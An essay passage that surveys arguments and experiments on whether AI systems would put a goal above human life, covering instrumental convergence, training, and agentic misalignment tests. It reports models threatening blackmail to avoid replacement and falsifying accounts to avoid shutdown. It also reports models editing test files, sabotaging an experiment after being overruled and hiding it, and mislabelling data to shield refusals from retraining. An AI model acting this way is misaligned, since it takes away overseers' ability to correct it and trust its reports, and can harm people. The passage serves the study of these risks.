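J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the pessimists more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random, and asks what she would probably do. He assumes that every possible outcome is equally likely to please her, and that knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes another.

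In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. In the small case, the machine preferred survival three times in four because it could choose what to do after surviving. If staying on instead led to one of the other three states at random, the machine would have to compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of those three. With rewards spread symmetrically around their mean, it would be equally likely to prefer staying on or shutting down.

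When Sia has more than two actions to choose from, or has later choices to make, Gallow does find some biases. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. If Sia is very disruptive, staying alive may even leave more to chance than ending her life. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

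Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't willing to spend the time it would take to become one. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. The reply that a superintelligence could gain power with very little sacrifice assumes something about Sia's desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants.

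Gallow's assumption that desires are random is easy to question. A machine that wants less waste will like two nearly identical clean worlds about equally, and his assumption of independence rules that out. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, he agreed that this was the right point to challenge and asked critics which probability distribution they would use instead.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, and finds more truth in the original idea. He also considers an agent with random goals, but doesn't assume that its desires for different outcomes are independent. In his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely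 to choose it. If the extra control extends in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

Survival roughly fits this description. An agent that is destroyed can no longer affect anything. If it survives, it could get about the same result by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

But few real choices are so simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers A, which guarantees it a good outcome,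 while B gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3, so which position has more power depends on what the agent wants.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong rivals.

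He adds that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If friends are ordering pizza and everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Defenders of the argument can accept much of this. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the full case for catastrophe, but he says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Gallow's even odds on survival are therefore not very reassuring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the case for avoiding shutdown doesn't need a bias across random goals, because a machine whose goal requires it to keep running for some time will achieve less of that goal if it is shut down earlier. This establishes that shutdown would set back the machine's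 goal, but not how much harm the machine would do to prevent it.

### A goal that is already known

In the waste scenario, we know the machine's goal, so we don't have to average over possible goals and most of the dispute about random desires no longer matters. A machine whose goal is for the world to produce less waste has no reason to count sheep in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. It also doesn't matter whether most other goals would favour survival.

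The scenario therefore depends less on instrumental convergence than the paperclip story does, because the goal itself conflicts with people's presence. If the order is to prevent new waste, the reply in *The Veto Variable* applies directly, since the machine has to keep working or leave behind something that will. An order to clear an existing heap is closer to Gallow's quart-of-milk example, because the machine has no reason to stay on once the job is done.

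Unlike in Tarsney's pizza order, the machine would also be competing with people for power, because they want to go on living and buying things and its goal is to stop the waste. Nearly absolute power could raise its score from 60 to almost 100. Power wouldn't improve the score if the goal were a modest fixed target that recycling was sure to meet.

But the scenario relies much more heavily on the assumption that the system has a single overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises convergence stories for treating an intelligent agent as a unified optimiser whose one goal determines everything it does. Agents with several goals have to compromise between them, as Thorstad does when he leaves the bank alone.

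A second concern can change the off-switch calculation completely. Suppose the machine also cares about its owner's wishes and loses h points for defying them. It now disables the switch only if

c + h < 60q

Since q can't be more than 1, any h of 60 or more rules this out, even if disabling the switch has no other downside. The machine would still count shutdown as a loss but would accept it.

As with the penalty for killing, a fixed h is no longer enough if the score adds up for long enough. The concern for people has to grow with what is at stake, or be a rule that no gain can outweigh. The waste scenario can happen only if the machine lacks any such concern, or gives it so little weight that reducing waste outweighs everyone's lives.

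## Does the training of today's models give them such a goal?

Developers build a language model by training a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program changes these numbers little by little so that the network scores better on some measure. Nobody writes an overriding goal into the model. What the finished model pursues depends on which behavior scored well in training and on what users later ask it to do.

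The leading models of 2026 are trained in three main stages. They learn to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, and then to solve problems whose solutions a computer can check. A goal that a model puts above human life would have to come from one of these stages, or from a user's request that the model had not been trained to pursue with restraint.

### Predicting text

During the first stage, the model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then looks up the word that the writer actually used and gives the model a penalty of

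−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to that word. Suppose the passage begins "She threw the empty bottle in the" and continues with "bin". If the model gave "bin" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave "bin" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make such penalties smaller, and repeats this through billions of texts.

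Training a model to predict the next word doesn't reward it for changing anything in the world. The text is already written, so the model can't make the next word easier to predict by cleaning up waste. The text also comes from writers with different aims. A model has to predict a recycling leaflet, an oil company's annual report and a murderer's speech in a novel, so one that steered every passage towards reducing waste would do badly.

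The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their version of the objection on this stage. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a system that becomes intelligent mainly by imitating people will roughly copy people's goals along with their reasoning. They retell a version of Bostrom's story in which the machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. They find it hard to imagine a current language model doing this. By 2025, models had become excellent at reasoning and still didn't seem to be maximizers of any kind.

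Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make the stronger claim, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that systems that learn only by imitating people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took over the world and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and its training would have strongly discouraged that behavior.

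A commenter on an online forum objected that the only reason people have never taken over the world is that they couldn't, and that some certainly would have if they could. This weakens the first half of the argument. The second half is stronger, since even the commenter was fairly confident that most people wouldn't want everyone dead, although nobody has evidence about how people would behave with that much power. But models also imitate fictional villains, and a good imitation of one who wants to destroy the world will show the same goal, at least in the text the model writes.

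The argument covers only pure imitators, and none of the leading models is a pure imitator any more. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think agents of this second kind could cause human extinction.

### Learning what people prefer

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions. To make it useful, developers have people rate its answers, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. Many developers also write a document, often called a constitution, that describes the character they want the model to have, and use another model to judge answers against it.

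Training on ratings discourages a model from pursuing waste cleanup above everything else. A proposal to kill people gets a bad rating, and so does a reply about landfill when the user asked for a birthday poem. Over many thousands of ratings, training rewards the model for switching aims whenever the user changes the subject.

However, the judge stays the same from one subject to the next. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, explains how ratings can reward a rule that nobody intended. Suppose the judge has correct beliefs about 95 questions out of 100. A model that always tells the truth gets 95 good ratings, while a model that works out what the judge believes and says that gets 100. Training favours the second model, even though the two give identical answers to 95 of the questions.

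When Karnofsky says such a system has an "aim", he means only that it selects actions to reach a particular result, as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate. It doesn't need to desire anything. Pleasing the judge is useful on every subject, so it is a more likely overriding aim than getting rid of waste. In chat models it tends to show up as flattery. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, worries about chatbots that agree with users' delusions and links this to cases of psychosis and suicide. The harm is serious, but it comes from giving people too much of what they seem to want.

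### No goals of their own

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, says current models show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he explains this by comparing training with evolution. Evolution kept the animals that survived and reproduced, so all of an animal's abilities developed to serve its survival. Training keeps the parameters that make a model better at its tasks, and doesn't reward the model's own survival. Drexler thinks training is closer to the breeding of dogs and cattle, because breeders selected for usefulness to people even when this left the animals less fit for the wild.

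Heylighen goes further and says that language models have no autonomous goals. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself, and its values grow out of that need. If the electricity fails, a language model stops, and the data centre's staff have to restore the supply. The model can form goals only as steps towards a goal that a user has given it. He concludes that we shouldn't worry about AI systems wanting to exterminate humanity.

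Drexler says that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways, that AI poses serious risks, and that the argument for instrumental convergence is correct when a system really does act on final goals. He also points out that models learn from text about people who want to live and to gain power, and that some contexts can bring out the same behaviour in a model. He expects such learned patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives.

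Drexler claims that a drive to survive doesn't appear by default, and that people can build very capable systems without one. He says he only has to show that some designs avoid the danger, whereas his opponents have to show that none do. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every sufficiently capable machine must turn dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the systems companies will actually build.

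Even if Heylighen's stronger claim is true, the waste scenario could still hold, because the machine in the story has no goal of its own either. Its goal comes from its owner, and a user can give a language model a goal by typing a sentence. A model that adopted any goal from a user and weighed nothing else would fit the story. So we also need to know what else the model weighs. In the off-switch calculation, the machine left the switch alone if it lost enough points, h, for defying its owner. A user's prompt can supply a language model's goal, but the penalty h has to come mostly from training.

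Heylighen argues that models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they are trained on, and that the remaining difficulty is making sure they apply those values intelligently.

### Two conversations about saving the world

Thorstad tested this on an example from Russell in which someone asks a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system reads all the medical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

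Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it answered that it wouldn't, because its goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives. Thorstad's prompt had specified only the aim of curing cancer, and the model's answer added the reasons people have for that aim.

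Another user got a very different result by telling Google's Gemini to end world hunger with no constraints. Gemini first proposed better logistics and less waste. When the user reminded it that it had no constraints, it proposed rewriting the human genome so that people could digest cellulose. The user then reminded it that it still had to obey the laws of physics, and it proposed confiscating all land, abolishing markets and setting population quotas.

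We can't infer from either conversation what an agent would do with the same order. Both models were writing about an imaginary machine, so GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing and Gemini had no real land to confiscate. A model that has learned from thousands of novels can write a ruthless character as easily as a kind one.

The users also gave strong hints. Thorstad named the atrocity in the question, which made it easy to recognise. An agent partway through a long research project would have to recognise on its own that an efficient next step was an atrocity. The Gemini user kept insisting that there were no limits, which was close to asking for an extreme answer.

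Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also point out that a model might go by what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about how its work will be scored when a task resembles its training exercises. Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with the wrong goals may still appear helpful and obedient because that is useful to it.

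### Tasks that a computer can check

GPT-4o also predates OpenAI's reasoning models, which go through much more of the third kind of training. In this stage, developers set problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks where the code has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

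This stage of training doesn't reward a model for thinking like a person, so a bizarre solution that passes the tests scores as well as an ordinary one. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that this is very similar to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes couldn't understand. If models got their roughly human goals from imitation, those goals may drift as this stage improves performance on checkable tasks. Salib and Goldstein's objection to the paperclip story is therefore strongest for a kind of model that they acknowledged the industry was already moving away from.

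This training can go wrong through reward hacking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded every solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

Training can also go wrong when the score is a good one. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that earned a high score during training but diverges from the intended goal in new situations. One of Thorstad's examples is a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also learned the goal of collecting keys, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

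Thorstad accepts that both problems are real but doubts that they would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity. The key collector was a very simple system. Current language models have learned from text on nearly every subject, and any of them can explain why hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut would be a mistake. But the models that edited their tests could presumably have explained what tests are for, so being able to explain a task's purpose may not be enough to make a model pursue it.

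### Does a model learn to pursue the score itself?

Each task in the third stage has its own target, so the stage doesn't encourage a lasting interest in waste or any other subject. But in every task, an automated process called a grader scores the model's work. If this stage gives a model one goal that it carries from task to task, that goal is probably a high score from the grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, call this reward-seeking.

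Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that the two disagreed. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the preferences were the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same task, and compared how often each behaved dishonestly:

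difference = rate when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt instead, but models sometimes recognised this as a test and answered accordingly. The documents also had to describe the leadership's wishes, because a model with the goal of pleasing OpenAI might otherwise have assumed that the company agreed with its grader.

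Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during its reinforcement learning. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish its programming task only with that tool. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24 per cent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a difference of 78 points. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out.

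A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern. So did tests involving harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership, without mentioning the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

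The experiment is limited to a single training run of one family of models, without the safety training that OpenAI normally adds. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. Training a model on false documents may also change it in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so if the method found nothing in another model, the cause could be either the model or the documents.

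They also tested Redwood's two test-editing models. In a simple test of programming style, the first model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in its original version and 86 after it had learned to cheat. The second model's shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one behaviour.

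Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reported that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how far this can go by training a large model on many tasks it could cheat on. The training was a stand-in for a run without the company's usual precautions. In simulated tests, the model went beyond cheating and attacked computer systems.

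A reward-seeking model would be unreliable at cleaning up waste, because it might be able to satisfy its grader with forged figures. It could still be dangerous. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model has no reason to behave as intended when no grader is present, and that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the scoring process. People would then be obstacles to it for the same reason they are to the paperclip maximizer.

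Developers hope that the character they give a model in the second stage will last through reinforcement learning in the third. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model to follow a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward cheating on programming tests, and the model learned to cheat. Some of its character survived, since it still cheated less than a model without the constitution on written tasks unlike the programming ones. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good character if developers reward it directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that beneficial traits taught this way carried over to other subjects and lasted under prompts designed to break them. Whether the third stage undoes the second therefore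 depends on how well developers design thousands of scores.

### Training models to keep going

Companies also want models that can finish long projects. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from this demand. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. They argue that a long project keeps running into obstacles, so a system that can finish one must be good at getting round them and must not give up. Such a system behaves as though it has a goal, whatever is going on inside it. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but never plays less hard to be fair. A machine trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall.

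Drexler replies to this kind of example that a system that has learned to win a game hasn't learned to want to play. Stockfish plays to win, but it does nothing to get another game or to stop its owner from closing the program. This is reassuring about chess, where nothing on the board represents the owner, but less so about a system that runs a city's refuse collection for a year, because the owner, the budget and the off switch can all affect whether it succeeds.

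There is some evidence that long tasks make models less single-minded, at least when they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is a different mistake each time. If a model given the same task ten times always ends up wrong in the same way, its error is all bias. If it goes wrong in ten unrelated ways that cancel out on average, its error is all variance. They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence:

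incoherence = error from variance / total error

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the time a model spent reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they measured. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though not all. The researchers therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the waste scenario, where the machine has to work towards the same end through a huge number of steps. But as models improve, they will have to become more consistent to finish longer projects, and we can't tell from this measure what they will then be consistent about.

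MIRI's researchers think training gives a system unpredictable stand-ins for what it rewarded, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. In their view, a superintelligence told to eliminate waste would probably pursue something else that nobody had asked for. They think developers are so far from being able to choose a superintelligence's goal that a "be careful what you wish for" disaster isn't realistic at present. MIRI still expects everyone to die, even though it agrees with the critics that step 1 is likely to fail.

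## Do today's models put a goal above people when tested?

Arguments about training can't settle what a finished model will do when its task conflicts with somebody's interests, so researchers have created such conflicts in simulated companies and worlds where nobody gets hurt. In the off-switch calculation, h is the number of points a model loses for defying people. A model that harms someone to finish its task behaves as though h is too small, at least in that situation.

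### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies, usually with a goal such as serving American interests. In one scenario, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

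The reasoning behind the threats often resembled that of Russell's coffee robot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from this test in which the model wrote that it couldn't serve American interests once the company had shut it down. It acknowledged that its plan could count as blackmail, called this "an ethical gray area", and went ahead because the stakes were high.

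In another version, Kyle was trapped in a server room and could die from lack of oxygen. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services. The model could cancel the alert, but its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the 16 models cancelled it in at least some runs.

The researchers also added explicit instructions, including one not to jeopardise human safety. These made harmful behaviour less common but didn't stop it, so instructions in the prompt can apparently raise h, but not by enough.

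The usual criticism is that the choice is contrived. The emails put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. Real agents have more options, and real inboxes are full of irrelevant messages. The researchers acknowledged that the server-room version was even more artificial. A rate of 96 per cent in such a scene is therefore almost no guide to how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. But the criticism does less to defend the claim that training has made models put people first, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute that claim.

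Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. This suggests that an obvious test makes a model look safer than it is. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show why it acts.

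### Repeats on newer models

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4 through three such tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. Later Claude models do much better. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment evaluation, The Next Web (2026) reported.

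A score of zero on the blackmail test is weaker evidence if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas structured like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those dilemmas. Opus 4.5's score of zero is therefore better evidence, although the blackmail scenario was public by then and may have been in its training text.

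To explain this behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues point out that almost all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of chat without tools. They think that when the model had to act as an agent in an unfamiliar scene, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in science fiction. In the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An experimental model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

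There is good evidence that role-play learned from fiction explains part of the behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models have a hidden, permanent wish to survive, because such a wish shouldn't depend on the character's name. The behaviour could still do harm, because if an agent has a working email account, the victim receives the same threat whether or not the model was playing a part. The waste scenario is also a well-known kind of story, so an order to rid the world of waste might prompt a model to play the machine in it.

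The results also suggest that the reasons given in training examples matter more than the behaviour they show. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant turned down a similar temptation lowered the rate at which it gave in only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Newer models still fail other tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. In one, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment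 without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

In another workplace, the founder of a failing start-up asked the agent for help that involved hiding from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that agents covered up violent crime as well as fraud.

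These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find its weak spot. The samples are also small. By the statistical method they use, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16 per cent.

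No model in either workplace pursued an assigned goal regardless of the harm. In the fraud cases, the models were too obedient to a dishonest user. The sabotage is almost the opposite of the waste scenario, because the agent put its own ethical objection above its order. A model that puts its principles above its orders is less likely to carry out a lethal order, but its owner also can't count on it to stop when told to.

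Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Unlike Claude Opus 4, it didn't clearly behave better when it suspected a test. Suspecting a test may make a model more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because nothing seems to be at stake.

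### A person in the way

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models that controlled a simulated delivery robot carrying a gun. The models saw through the robot's camera, and their only job was to deliver a package. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, shot no one.

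Shooting the attacker could be an attempt to protect the worker, so it doesn't show that a model valued the package above a life. The protester case is more troubling because GPT-5.6 used lethal force during a job that hardly mattered, though it may have treated the protester's aggression as a threat. This matches the motive of the paperclip maximizer, which kills people because they are obstacles. Nothing in the task rewarded having fewer people.

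The main weakness is again the setting. A delivery robot has no use for a gun, so a model might infer that it is meant to use the one provided, and it might take the simulation for a video game in which players routinely shoot people. But three of the models never shot anyone in the same setting, so not all current language models shoot a person who blocks their way.

### Money, copies and survival

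*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) applies Bostrom's thought experiment to language models. It uses a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to check whether models adopt instrumental goals that nobody gave them. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning would make models such as OpenAI's o1 more prone to this than models trained mainly on people's ratings. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

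This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since the user hadn't asked for copies but they could earn more money. But any competent planner has to find useful intermediate steps, and most of them are harmless. Copying a program doesn't injure anyone, so the result is more relevant to whether a model finds instrumental goals (part of step 3) than to whether it puts them above people.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to protect themselves and a dishonest way to do it. In their first experiment, a model managed the accounts of a fictional company whose board would replace it after repeated losses. The company made a profit for two years, then a loss for three. All four models reported the profits correctly. By the final year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3 in two of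 five. Models often altered the underlying data too, and all but GLM-4.5 denied it when the researchers asked afterwards.

The prompt had included a secret note telling the model that nobody would monitor its changes to the data, which came close to inviting it to cheat. Lu and colleagues then added a warning that the board would also dismiss the model for failing to do its job fairly. GLM-4.5 stopped cheating, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated in all five runs.

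For their larger test, the researchers generated 1,000 dilemmas in areas such as medicine, transport and defence. Each offered an ethical choice that could lead to the model's shutdown and an unethical one that would preserve it. The models had to give both the "superficial thoughts" they would show users and the "true inner thoughts" nobody would ever see. GPT-5-Chat chose the unethical option in 0.9 per cent of its superficial answers and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones, the highest inner rate among the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-oss-120B had the lowest inner rates, at about zero, but they mostly refused to answer.

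Asking a model for true thoughts that differ from its public ones strongly encourages it to write a character with something to hide, and both answers are only text. GPT-5-Chat's 92.7 per cent is therefore not a measure of how often it secretly puts its survival above everything else. When Lu and colleagues instead asked three small models for one plain choice, the models chose the unethical option in 4 to 8 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 46 per cent in their inner answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out a model's real reasons. They also instructed the model that wrote the dilemmas to leave out the bad consequences of the unethical choice, so the harm was less obvious than it could have been.

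A smaller result from the same paper is more relevant to the waste scenario. The researchers added a paragraph to the plain version stating that fulfilling the mission mattered most and that a model could no longer help anyone after shutdown. The unethical rate of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. The rates of the other two models rose from 4.1 to 9.9 per cent and from 6.3 to 14.1 per cent. An owner who stresses the task above everything else can therefore make a model less careful about people, an effect Bostrom assumes when he gives his AI a "sole goal".

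In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to answer the complaint about contrived choices by testing 21 models in realistic workplace scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful. In one example, an agent is summarising patient records for an overcrowded hospital while the doctors wait, and it exposes private data by sending the records to an outside service to save time. Another model judged whether the agents' reasoning and actions were risky, and people checked some of its judgments. Risky behaviour appeared across the models, so it doesn't depend on forcing a contrived choice. But the rates changed strongly with the character assigned to the agent and with whether the prompt presented the situation as real. The hospital example is closer to ordinary bad judgment under pressure than to a goal that outranks human life.

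### Is there a stable goal behind the behaviour?

An AI that wiped out humanity to clean up waste would have to consistently pursue the same goal, including in situations its owner never foresaw. One bad choice in one scenario doesn't establish that a model has such a goal. A better test changes the circumstances and checks whether the model's actions change as the supposed goal would require.

Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped to run a surveillance system. The models had to judge only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the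 wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers said this about the "compliant" label instead, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent.

The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence caused the difference. These models acted as though they were trying to preserve a certain kind of refusal, which looks more like a goal than anything in the blackmail runs. But the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other developers made far fewer errors under the first warning. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, mostly because it then declined to give a label. The models' consistent aim was also to protect refusals to do harm, which counts against the idea that they would carry out a lethal order.

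Goals can also come from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes towards a marked square. The model could see the whole maze as text. It chose one of the best available moves 97 per cent of the time in mazes 7 squares wide and 79 per cent of the time in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests the model was heading for the goal rather than repeating a habit such as turning right.

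When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. With two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

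The researchers also trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and recovered a blurred map of the maze. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real maze would have been correct on the blurred map, so the model was often moving towards the right place but using an inaccurate map. The researchers could read its next move from its activity with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. They could read all of its next five moves correctly only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing.

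This supports a modest version of step 1. A goal given in the prompt guided the model's moves, and its internal activity held information that fits such a goal. But this was one small model in a toy world. Altering the activity at any single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers couldn't show that it was guided by the map they read from that activity.

### Wrong every time, or wrong at random

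Hägele and colleagues, whose finding that longer tasks make models' errors less consistent came up in connection with training, measure consistency with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

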